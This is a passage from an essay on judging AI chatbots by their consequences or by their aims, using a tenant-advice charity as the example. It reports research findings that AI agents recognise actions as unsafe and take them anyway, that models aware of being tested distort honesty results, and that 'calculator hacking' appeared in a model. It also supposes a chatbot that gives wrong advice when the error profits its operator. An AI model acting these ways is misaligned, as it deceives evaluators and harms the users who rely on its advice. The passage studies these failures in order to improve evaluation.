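Capability probably affects impact scores more than refusal tests, because explaining a tenant's rights correctly requires knowing the law, while refusing a dangerous request requires little knowledge. More capable models can also do more damage, and *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* reports preliminary evidence from several benchmarks that they misbehave more on their own initiative or are easier to attack. A model's average impact could therefore rise while its worst outputs become more harmful.

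### The case for looking at consequences anyway

Consequences still matter. A tenant who loses her home because of bad advice is no better off if the chatbot had good aims. If the charity is choosing a chatbot for next month, and the questions will be similar to last month's, it can reasonably choose the one with the better effects. Aims matter most when the situation changes and past scores are no longer a good guide, because they help predict what a model will do. Someone who cares only about consequences therefore has a reason to care about alignment too.

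Rules and intentions are also hard to measure. Desai and colleagues found that different tests of refusal often disagreed with each other, as did tests of bias and of the ability to detect unsafe content. In several benchmarks in the *Taxonomy* review, agents recognised an action as unsafe and did it anyway, so a model that can state the right rule may not follow it. A model that recognises when it is being tested could distort the result of an honesty test as easily as an impact score. If the charity replaced impact scores with a list of rules, it would still have many of the same problems.

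Imperfect scores can still reveal faults in a model. Williams and colleagues showed that their simulation would have revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 before its release. Comparing two versions of a model is also easier than measuring either one exactly, because a constant error cancels out, as long as the update hasn't changed whatever the judge overrates. However, for GPT-5.4, the simulation's forecasts were no better overall than assuming that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as before.

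A single bad reply can be more informative than thousands of good ones because it proves that the chatbot can fail in that way, but it doesn't prove that the chatbot has bad aims. If the chatbot wrongly tells a tenant that her landlord can evict her without a reason, the charity can put the current law in the prompt and ask again. If the advice is now correct, the chatbot probably lacked knowledge. If the advice is still wrong, but only when the mistake would earn the chatbot's operator money, the charity has much better evidence of a problem with the chatbot's aims.
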